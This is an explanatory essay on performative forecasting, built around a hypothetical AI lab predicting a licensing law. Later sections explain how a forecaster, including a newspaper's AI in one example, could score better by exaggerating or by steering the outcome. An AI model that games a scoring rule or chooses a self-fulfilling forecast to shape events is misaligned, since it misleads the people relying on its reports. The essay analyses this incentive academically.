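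However, a condition about the release date, which the lab controls, does not account for legislators who react to the published figures. The conditions would have to cover every way the forecast could affect the law, a requirement that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij state precisely in a theorem. The lab could never list every response a legislator might have.

### The forecasts OpenAI commissioned for GPT-4

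OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in March 2023, describes an exercise of this kind. OpenAI worried that racing between AI developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward more powerful systems, which it called acceleration risk. To learn how releasing GPT-4 might contribute to this risk, it recruited expert forecasters based on their track records in competitive forecasting. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was one of four people OpenAI credited with the work on acceleration forecasting.

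The forecasters predicted how changes to the timing, communication strategy and commercialization method of GPT-4's release would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They expected several changes to reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launching GPT-4, and cited acceleration risk as one reason. It reported no further delay and announced the model on March 14, 2023. It did not say whether it had followed the forecasters' view on publicity, but it said recent releases had shown that a quiet launch has limited effect, particularly when a model has new, easy-to-use abilities. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's international effects would come mostly from increased demand for competing products in other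 countries.

The system card gives the direction of the predicted effects but not the questions, the indicators, the number of forecasters or any of their probabilities. If a six-month delay would have cut the chance of a rushed release by a rival from 60% to 58%, the delay was probably not worth much to OpenAI, but a cut to 20% might have justified it. Without the probabilities, nobody outside OpenAI can score the forecasts, even for the launch that took place. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

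The forecasters predicted the effects of choices OpenAI could make. The "day after" planning that Curi reported in 2026 started from a disaster instead, so it was less suited to choosing a release date.

### Whether executives can predict their own choice

The executives at the invented lab will read the forecast and choose the release date. Philosophers disagree about whether people in that position can assign a probability to the choice they are making. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that they can't, and Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis that people who are still deciding don't give any of their options a probability of zero or one from the strong thesis that they don't give their options any probability at all.

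The main arguments for the strong thesis concern bets. One way to measure how likely someone thinks an event is would be to find the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Someone whose price is $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains puts the chance of rain at 30%.

Spohn argued that a person's bets on their own acts don't reveal how likely they think those acts are. Suppose an executive leans toward delaying a model but would release it for a gain of more than $4 million. A bet on release that costs $10 million and pays $15 million would gain $5 million, so the executive should buy it and release the model. A bet that costs $4 million and pays $6 million has the same odds but would gain only $2 million, so the executive should refuse it. The executive's choice depends on the size of the gain, so an observer can't use it to infer how likely the executive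 thinks a release is.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a different bet. Suppose the executive prefers delay, and someone offers a bet that pays $100 if the lab delays. The executive can buy the bet and then delay, so any price up to $100 is acceptable. If the highest acceptable price measures probability, the executive must be certain of delaying. But in Levi's view, someone who is certain of delaying no longer has release as an option, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. He accepts that they could do so without contradiction, but considers such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

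Rabinowicz objects that Levi's executive is willing to both buy the bet and delay, which doesn't show a willingness to buy the bet alone. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi answers that a person who controls both acts can choose to do both, so that doubt doesn't arise. Rabinowicz grants that ordinary bets can't measure these probabilities, because the offer of a bet changes the person's reasons for acting. But he thinks this is a problem with the bets, and that the probabilities may exist anyway.

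Rabinowicz also thinks the probabilities could be useful. Executives who consider a delay very unlikely and not very attractive can spend less time analyzing it. The probabilities are more clearly useful to the lab's compliance staff, who don't choose the release date but need the overall 30% to decide how much to spend on preparing for a law.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the strong thesis and warns that it would leave gaps in the ordinary theory of probability. For example, the probability of the law given release is usually defined as the probability of both happening divided by the probability of release. If the executives have no probability for release, there is nothing to divide by, and the lab's conditional forecasts would seem to be undefined.

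Conditional forecasts still make sense if we treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from other probabilities. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote a 1929 passage in which Frank Ramsey held that a person can have a degree of belief in a result given an act without having a definite degree of belief in the act. Rabinowicz also allows this, and Levi's theory of choice relies on the probabilities of consequences given each option. So the lab can ask for conditional forecasts whether or not it can assign probabilities to its own decisions.

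James Joyce, another critic of Levi, thinks people can hold beliefs about what they are about to do. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that these beliefs are so closely connected to the causes of the act that a person can create evidence about it that is stronger than any pattern in their past behavior. For example, if an executive who has never missed a launch date decides to miss this one, that decision is better evidence about the launch than the executive's record.

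Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words, because Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have called intentions. Beliefs and intentions differ in what supports them. A rival predicts the lab's release date from evidence, such as its past launches and recent hiring. An executive at the lab forms an intention by considering the reasons for and against releasing. If the lab misses the date, the rival was wrong about the facts, whereas the executive failed to carry out the intention or changed course. An announced intention can also become a promise, and central banks have learned to treat such announcements with care.

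According to Liu and Price, Joyce also accepts that people who are still deciding may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. This is sensible advice for the lab's executives. If the team tells them they have a 75% chance of releasing on schedule, they shouldn't count the forecast as a reason to do so.

People who don't make the decision can still predict it. In *When will GPT-4 be announced?*, dschwarz (2022) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the date. The combined estimate from the 129 people who answered was March 18, 2023, four days after the actual announcement, though they may have settled on it only shortly before the announcement. The lab's own forecasting team can predict the executives' decision in the same way if the team has no part in making it.

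Such predictions are less reliable if the executives see them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and the situation. An executive who reads the prediction could defy it, like Harel's growers who set out to discredit an economist. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem because the team can estimate what would follow from each choice without predicting which one the executive will make.

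### Conditional forecasts that point the wrong way

A conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Suppose the lab is waiting for safety test results that will become public whatever it decides. The team replaces its earlier estimates with new ones that take the tests into account.

| Test results | Chance of these results | Chance of the law if the lab releases | Chance of the law if the lab delays |
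| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Bad | 20% | 80% | 60% |

Delaying lowers the chance of the law by 10 percentage points after good results and by 20 points after bad ones. But suppose everyone knows that the lab will delay only if the results are bad. A forecaster can then infer bad results from a delay and good results from a release, and so gives the law a 60% chance after a delay and a 40% chance after a release. An executive who compares only these figures will wrongly conclude that delay makes the law more likely.

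If the results were bad and the executive acted on that conclusion, releasing the model to avoid the 60% chance of a law, the chance would rise to 80%. Yet neither conditional forecast was wrong. If many labs followed the same rule in the same circumstances, about 60% of delays and 40% of releases would be followed by a licensing law, so checking the forecasts' calibration would not reveal the problem.

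To find the effect of the decision, the team has to keep the chances of good and bad results the same for both options. If the lab released regardless of the results, the law's chance would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%. If it delayed regardless of the results, the chance would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. Always delaying would therefore lower the chance by 12 percentage points compared with always releasing.

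The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, found a similar ambiguity in a play-money market on nuclear war in 2022. Its prices implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. The zone might lead to a dangerous clash between NATO and Russian aircraft. But the declaration might also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. The difference between the two probabilities would then overstate the danger of the zone itself.

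The same problem arises in medicine. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, even though both diseases affect the lungs. Those patients had done well because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Using the predictions to send low-risk patients home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

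Some of what people infer from a delay still belongs in the forecast. If the test results were secret, legislators might take a delay as a sign that the model was dangerous and begin drafting a bill, so the delay would have helped cause any law that followed. But in the lab's example the results are public, and the forecaster mistakenly attributes to the delay what the bad results would have caused anyway.

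### Estimating what a delay would do

The simplest remedy is to condition on the test results as well as the decision. The team would ask four questions, one for each combination of good or bad results with release or delay, and the answers would be the four estimates in the table. Zezulka and Genin argue for predicting the outcome under each available decision, and they point out that people with different goals can all use such predictions. For example, a safety campaigner who wants a licensing law and an executive who opposes one could accept the same four estimates and still disagree about what the lab should do.

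This works only if the team includes everything important that influences both the decision and the law. For example, a rival's accident could make the executives more cautious and legislators more alarmed. The team would have to include it too, or delays would again look more dangerous than they are. But the team should not condition on anything the decision causes, such as public anger after a release, because that would remove part of the effect it wants to measure. The blogger dynomight thinks separating these two kinds of factors is usually hard and sometimes impossible. The team also has to define "bad" results before it sees them.

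Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of questions, so ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far more than a human team could sensibly consider. Alexander (2026) suggests in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters could handle them for somewhat higher computing costs. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the AI forecasters had since improved on conditional questions but were still behind the best humans. At least one company already combines many conditional forecasts into a causal one, though no study has shown how well this works.

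The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what it causes. They can't do this with a real legislature, so good results in the game wouldn't establish how well the forecasters understand politics.

One of the lab's four estimates would be especially hard to check. If the lab always releases after good results, nobody will observe a delay after good results, so the team's 30% for that case would rest on judgment alone, however many models the lab released.

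The lab could decide by coin toss. Its decision then wouldn't depend on the test results, so forecasters would learn nothing about those results from hearing that it had delayed. They should then give the law a 36% chance after a delay and 48% after a release. The blogger dynomight describes a version that usually leaves the choice to the decision-maker, who first rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, the decision-maker cancels the bets and decides freely, perhaps with the help of the forecasts. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker tosses a coin to decide.

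Even a one-in-twenty chance is hard to defend if the coin flip could commit the lab to releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. The lab could more safely randomize between options that its safety staff already accept, such as two launch dates a month apart or two levels of publicity. Forecasters would also have to believe that the lab would act on the result of the flip. A single release gives only one outcome, so randomizing would make the forecasts easier to interpret but wouldn't produce enough data to confirm them.

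A close vote can sometimes approximate a random choice. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed election markets in which bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that chance largely decides the winner. The lab could similarly ask what would happen if its board chose delay by a single vote. But a divided board, unlike a united one, might leak its disagreement to the press and alarm legislators.

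The executives could also fix the release date before the tests begin. The date would then carry no information about the results, though it might still reflect other worries they had kept to themselves. But the lab would lose its ability to respond to bad results, which is a lot to lose for a clearer forecast.

If the lab won't commit to a decision in advance, the team can ask forecasters to imagine that something outside the lab forced the decision. It might ask how likely the licensing law would be to pass if a lottery forced the lab to delay for six months, whatever the test results. A lottery works better than a regulator's order, because a government willing to order a delay would probably also be more willing to pass the law.

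No such lottery will take place, so nobody can score the answer, and its accuracy depends on the forecaster's understanding of cause and effect. The team can still check that it is consistent with the other estimates. Forecasters who accept the figures in the table should put the law's chance at 36% if the lottery imposes a delay. If they answer 55%, they have probably assumed, without noticing, that a lab that delays must have had bad results.

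## Finding a forecast that stays true once published

Suppose the executives have settled on a release date, and the team gives the licensing law a 30% chance of passing if nobody outside the lab sees the estimate. If the lab publishes 30%, legislators, lobbyists and investors will react, and the chance may become 20% or 45%. The team could adjust the published figure to allow for this reaction, but people would then react to the new figure. It isn't obvious that the adjustments would ever end.

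The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public prediction can make it false. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani argued that a public prediction can be correct even though people react to it.

### Why a correct forecast can exist

Grunberg and Modigliani imagined a market in which someone publishes a forecast of a commodity's price. Suppliers read the forecast and change their plans, which changes the price. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) writes this as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published price, *p* is the price that results and *R* is the reaction function. The forecast is correct if *R*(*P*) = *P*, which means that *P* is a fixed point of *R*. At least one fixed point exists if the price stays within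 limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the resulting price jump.

A graph shows why. For the licensing law, the horizontal axis is the published figure and the vertical axis is the true chance, both running from 0% to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. At the left edge the lab publishes 0%, and the curve starts on or above the diagonal because the true chance can't be below 0%. At the right edge the lab publishes 100%, and the curve ends on or below the diagonal because the true chance can't be above 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and the figure at that point is a correct forecast.

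Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls in 1954. A poll may have a bandwagon effect, in which voters move to the candidate who is ahead, or an underdog effect, in which they move to the one who is behind. Either way, if voters' response is continuous, some published vote share will match the result. Votes come in whole numbers, so the response moves in steps, but with millions of voters the steps are too small to matter. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

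The theorem doesn't show which figure to publish. As Palacio-Vera points out, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the market, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast. If half of them ignore it, the correct figure changes. Grunberg and Modigliani nevertheless concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are the ones that arise even when the forecast is kept private. That is too optimistic for the licensing law, because the team could understand the legislature well and still have no idea how it would respond to a number from an AI lab.

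In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) also found, using a model of trade under uncertainty, that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Correcting a self-defeating forecast

In a hypothetical legislature where the law is popular but its opponents organize quickly, the true chance becomes 0.8 − 0.6*p* if the lab publishes the probability *p*, so each extra 10 points in the forecast lowers the chance by 6 points. Publishing 80% brings the chance down to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 32%. If the lab revises its forecast to 32%, the opponents relax and the chance rises to 61%. If it keeps publishing the latest chance, the next figures are 44%, 54%, 48% and 51%, before settling at 50%.

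The team can find the same answer by solving *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which gives 1.6*p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5. The revisions converge because each figure falls on the opposite side of 50% from the one before and is 60% as far away. The first is 30 points too high, the second 18 points too low and the third about 11 points too high. Suppose the reaction were stronger, so that each extra 10 points in the forecast lowered the chance by 12 points, and 50% were still the correct forecast. A forecast of 60% would then lead to 38%, then 64%, then 33%, and the team would never reach 50% by revising.

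Revising in public also relies on people reacting to each figure as if it were the first they had seen. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the machine-learning research, notes that the basic mathematical model leaves out people's memory of earlier forecasts. Legislators who had seen the lab publish 80%, 32% and 61% in a few weeks would probably stop believing it. The team should calculate its revisions before publishing, which it can do only if it knows the reaction function.

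In Palacio-Vera's own model, a forecaster can succeed with less information. The model contains "hermits," who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers," who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Everyone revises their expectations when those expectations prove wrong. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the forecast comes true only if people believe it.

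An earlier model, which Rothschild studied in 1964, is less encouraging. It describes a farm market in which prices swing as growers adjust their planting. According to Palacio-Vera, the price could settle if the published forecast was perfect, but never reached equilibrium otherwise. Both models also give people repeated chances to learn from their mistakes, which legislators deciding on a country's first licensing law have not had.

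### When more than one forecast is correct

Some reaction functions have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes *p*, the true chance becomes

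*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets is zero, so *f*(*p*) = *p* and the forecast is correct. But the three differ in what happens if the newspaper gets the figure slightly wrong. The slope in the table is how many points the true chance moves for each point added to the forecast, measured at the fixed point.

| Correct forecast | Slope | If the newspaper publishes | The true chance becomes | Repeated revision then leads to |
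| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.40 | 15% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.225 | 65% | 66.0% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 95% | 92.8% | 90% |

Revision returns to a fixed point after a small error if the slope there is between −1 and 1. At 60% the slope is steeper, so errors grow. A newspaper that starts at 50% revises to 48%, 45% and 41%, and eventually reaches 10%. One that starts at 70% moves to 72%, 74% and 76% on its way to 90%. If the slope stayed well within those limits everywhere, there would be only one fixed point and revision would always lead to it.

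A newspaper that knew this function could publish either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, and the bank's actual chance of a run would then match the published figure. Both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. By choosing between them, the newspaper would largely decide whether the bank suffered a run. A lab facing the same choice over a licensing law could pick the figure that suited it and truthfully say that its forecast was accurate.

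Oesterheld and colleagues discuss procedures in which the forecaster doesn't deliberately choose between fixed points. The forecaster works out how people would react to the current figure, treats that reaction as given, finds the best forecast for it, and repeats the process with the new figure. The starting figure determines which fixed point the forecaster reaches. If the lab faced the bank's reaction function and started from its private estimate of 30%, it would end at 10%. This removes some of the lab's discretion, but outsiders would need to know that the lab hadn't picked the starting figure to get a particular result.

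### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers distinguish between a forecast that fits the outcomes it influences and one that scores best after influencing them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term performative stability for the first property. A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that result from using it, so retraining it on those data would leave it unchanged. For example, a bank may charge higher interest to customers whom its model rates as risky, which may make them more likely to default. A stable model has to correctly predict how often they default at the higher interest rate.

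Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a single probability scored with a proper scoring rule, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. The 60% forecast of a bank run is therefore performatively stable, even though revising a forecast that is even slightly off 60% moves it further away.

A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score of all available forecasts, counting each one's effect on the outcome. In the bank example, the optimal forecast is 100%. Publishing it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, for an expected Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a correct forecast of 90%. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore has a reason to publish 100% instead of the fixed point, 90%. A forecast can also be both stable and optimal, as 50% is when the law's chance is 0.8 − 0.6*p*, with an expected score of 0.25.

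Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a forecaster can test stability using only the outcomes that follow the published forecasts, whereas testing optimality means comparing those outcomes with the ones every other forecast would have produced. A lab that published forecasts for hundreds of similar bills could see whether they were correct after people had reacted. To show that they were optimal, it would need to know how legislators would have reacted to forecasts it never published.

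Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges to a stable model. Their conditions, and those in most later work, require people's reactions to change gradually with the prediction. Schools often don't meet this requirement. For example, counselors may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so two students with almost the same prediction, one on each side of the cutoff, can have very different prospects.

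### Accurate forecasts that are no use

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction is possible however people react to a forecast, even if their reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. The forecaster first makes a long series of forecasts, using an algorithm that adjusts its forecasting rule after each outcome to correct for earlier errors. For each new case, the forecaster then uses one of those rules, picked at random. The guaranteed limit on average error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases in the series, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The guarantee doesn't help the lab, which has only one licensing law to learn from.

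Perdomo's method needs randomness because the true chance can jump as the forecast changes, which can leave no correct figure to publish. In his example, the true chance is one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is more than 50%, so every forecast is off by one point. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 50.1% will be right on average, because the errors cancel out.

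This kind of accuracy can hide large errors. Suppose the licensing law has a 70% chance of passing if the lab publishes 50% or less, because its supporters campaign harder, and a 30% chance if the lab publishes anything higher, because they relax. If the lab chose at random between 50% and 51% for many such laws, about half would pass. Its forecasts would be well calibrated as a group, but each would be wrong by about 20 points. Upward jumps are less of a problem. If a forecast above 50% encouraged the supporters and raised the chance from 20% to 80%, both 20% and 80% would be correct forecasts.

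Even in Perdomo's example, where each forecast is off by only about a percentage point, the coin-tossing forecaster has an expected Brier score of about 0.25, nearly the worst any fixed forecast could get. Publishing 0% would have made the true chance 1%, and publishing 100% would have made it 99%, so either would have had an expected score of 0.01. The forecasts near 50% match the outcomes on average, but they don't help predict which events will happen, and publishing them keeps the outcome uncertain.

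Aiming for accuracy can also do harm. A school district predicts which students will drop out so that it can help them, and it hopes those predictions turn out wrong. If it cared only about accuracy, it could withhold the help. Likewise, a lab that predicts a disaster could make its forecast more accurate by not helping to prevent it.

Good calibration isn't evidence that a forecaster had no influence on the outcomes. Perdomo points out that when forecasts meet his standard, the outcomes look as if the forecaster had predicted them well without influencing them.

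### Estimating how people react

A reaction function is hard to estimate from past forecasts. Laws pass more often after high forecasts partly because competent forecasters give high figures to laws that are likely to pass. To isolate the effect of the forecast, researchers need forecasts that differed for reasons unrelated to the laws' prospects.

Accidental errors in forecasts sometimes show how people react to them. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes one such error on the night of the 2018 US elections. At about 8:15 p.m., the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight jumped to a 60% chance that Republicans would win the House of Representatives, because of biased estimates from partial vote counts. Odds of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage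 points. Little else was happening that could explain the movement in bonds. The episode is good evidence that traders react to forecasts, but it isn't evidence about whether voters do.

Changes in rules can serve the same purpose. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of a French voting reform, which found that turnout in overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. Exit polls late in an election leave much less doubt than a forecast made months before a vote in the legislature, so the lab should expect a smaller reaction to its forecast.

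A lab could also create the differences itself by randomizing which forecasts it publishes. If it had private forecasts for several hundred state bills on AI, it could toss a coin to decide whether to publish each one, then compare how often bills passed with and without a published forecast. The comparison takes a lot of bills. If 40 of 100 bills passed with a published forecast and 30 of 100 passed without one, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of almost 7 points, so chance could easily explain it. Legislators in different states also talk to each other, so a forecast published for one state's bill could affect bills in the unpublished group. The method wouldn't work for a single national law, because there would be no comparison group.

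The coin toss would show the average effect of publishing but not how the effect changes with the figure published. To measure that, the lab would need to publish different figures for similar bills, and it can't honestly publish both 10% and 60% for bills it thinks are equally likely to pass. It could instead ask several outside forecasters for their honest estimates and choose at random which one to publicize. Or it could run a survey experiment that shows legislative staff different hypothetical figures and asks what they would do. Surveys are cheap, but people often don't do what they say they would.

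### Experiments with election forecasts

Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 Americans a hypothetical Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the equivalent chance of winning and some saw both. A vote share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 87% chance expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. Almost 9% of those who saw only a chance of winning gave that number, or one within a point of it, as the vote share. A reaction function therefore depends on how the forecaster expresses the forecast. A lab that says a bill has a 30% chance of passing may get a different response from one that says it will probably fall a few votes short.

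In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player had $15 and belonged to one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and players were told it raised their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast. When the forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even, turnout fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points from even, it fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

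Westwood and colleagues suggested that such forecasts may have affected the result in 2016, when Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2% after forecasters had given her a 70% to 99% chance of winning the presidency. To do so, the forecasts must have kept more of Clinton's supporters at home than Donald Trump's. In the game, the researchers found no evidence that it mattered whether a team was ahead or behind, so the case for an effect on the result depends on who was reading the forecasts. They point out that forecasting sites had mostly left-leaning audiences.

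Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, reviewed the argument that followed. Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, objected that participants had been underconfident, not overconfident. He had a point, because people told that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning estimated the chance at only about 70%. But they still expected a landslide, and someone deciding whether to vote may care more about the expected margin than the probability of winning.

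Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who had studied the same question, found no significant effect on voting intentions across four studies with 854 people. Westwood's team replied that 93% of the people in their own survey had said they would vote, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. That was why they had put a price on voting in the game. Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's estimate was too noisy to settle the matter and remained undecided about turnout.

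Field experiments on whether polls affect turnout have had mixed results. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed voters different polls before the 2010 elections for governor, and Westwood and colleagues list the effect on turnout as null. Other researchers telephoned voters with polls showing a closer race and raised turnout among the people they reached. Messages on postcards had no effect, perhaps because nobody read them.

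### Experiments with forecasts and AI

The closest experiment to the lab's problem varied forecasts about AI. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarizes a survey of 2,440 US adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They gave three groups a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060), and compared them with a control group. The earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three forecast groups together worried more than the control group, but their views on policy were no different.

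If voters responded to a licensing forecast the same way, their part of the reaction function would be almost flat, and the lab could largely ignore it. But Menon and Zhang tested forecasts about jobs, which readers may not connect with any particular bill. They also surveyed the public, while the people most likely to act on a forecast about a licensing law are legislators, lobbyists and investors.

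Predictions about a person's own behavior seem to influence people more. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people in total. In the basic version, box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. They told others that a random device had filled box B. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B.

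In one comparison, 45% of those who believed an AI had predicted their choice gave up the certain dollar, compared with 15% of those who believed the device was random. Across the first two experiments, telling participants that an AI had predicted their choice multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). No AI had predicted anything, so the effect came entirely from what participants believed. In hypothetical choices about matters such as job interviews, participants gave up the sure benefit in 27% of answers when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

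In the fourth experiment, 201 participants chose five times and learned the result after each round. The supposed AI always made the same prediction for a given participant, yet its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The accuracy rose among people whom the AI always predicted would take both boxes. They kept finding box B empty, which gave them an ordinary reason to take the dollar in box A as well. Naito and Shirado interpret the rise as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but this incentive is a simpler explanation for much of it. A lab's forecast could become more accurate in a similar way if investors and lobbyists acted on it and changed what legislators stood to gain.

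### Working with a rough reaction function

The lab will probably never know its reaction function well, but it may not need to. Suppose surveys and past cases suggest that publishing 30% would raise the law's chance to 33%. If the reaction function is roughly linear with slope *s*, the correct forecast in percent is 30 + 3/(1 − *s*). A slope of 0.2 gives about 34%, and a slope of −0.2 gives 32.5%. The team could therefore be wrong about whether higher published figures help or hurt the law and still publish a figure within two points of the correct forecast.

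The same ignorance would be a serious problem if the forecast were strongly self-fulfilling. With a slope of 0.9, the correct forecast is 60%. If the team published 34% because it believed the slope was 0.2, the true chance would be almost 37%. That error is small, but if the team revised its forecast to match, the chance would rise again, and repeated revisions would move the forecast toward 60%. Observers who saw the lab keep raising its estimate might conclude that support for the law was growing on its own.

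The team therefore needs to check whether a slope near 1 is plausible, which is easier than measuring the whole curve. It also needs to keep checking, because an event like Coxon's resignation can make an old estimate useless.

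## Rewarding accuracy when the forecaster can move the outcome

A team that can work out the fixed point still needs a reason to publish it. Suppose the lab rewards its forecasters for a good Brier score. If they publish a forecast of *p*, the true chance that the licensing law passes becomes 0.3 + 0.5*p*, so each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 5 points to the chance. An honest team would publish 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, but a different forecast would get a better expected score.

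| Published forecast | True chance of the law | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The 100% forecast is 20 points too high but still scores better than the honest one. Exaggerating adds 0.04 in squared error, but it also makes the law more certain to pass, which cuts the uncertainty term, *q*(1 − *q*), from 0.24 to 0.16. If the lab paid the team $10,000 × (1 − score), the team would expect $7,600 for the honest forecast and $8,000 for the exaggerated one.

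In a 1956 paper on scoring rules, John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

Some forecasters do think about their points this way. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a forecaster in the top 1% on the site CSET-Foretell, who was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster observed that a lawsuit would earn a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take years to confirm, by which time the points would no longer matter. The lab's question has the same asymmetry, because the law could pass in any month, but the team has to wait the full twelve months to learn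 that it didn't. A team member who plans to leave after six months can be scored only if the law passes before then, and so has a reason to forecast high.

### Improving the score by changing the outcome

Staff who can influence the legislature directly don't need to exaggerate. Suppose the law has a 30% chance of passing and the lab's lobbyists can push it down to 5%. The expected score for an honest forecast improves from 0.21 to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The forecasters understand politics no better than before, but anyone who looked only at their scores would think they had improved greatly. Pushing the chance up to 95% would give the same expected score.

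Fixing the forecast in advance doesn't remove the incentive. Once the team has committed to 30%, its expected score is 0.09 + 0.4*q*, so it gains by making the law less likely to pass. If it had committed to 70%, its expected score would be 0.49 − 0.4*q*, and it would gain by helping the law pass. Only a forecast of 50% removes the incentive, because it scores 0.25 whether or not the law passes.

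A modest bonus probably won't persuade anyone to sabotage a bill. It could matter more in small decisions that nobody would notice, such as which week to release the model or which legislator to call first.

### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. Under such a rule, honesty is the only way to get the best expected score when the forecast has no influence. But for every such rule, there are reaction functions with a single fixed point where a forecast other than the fixed point scores better. This happens even when people react only mildly.

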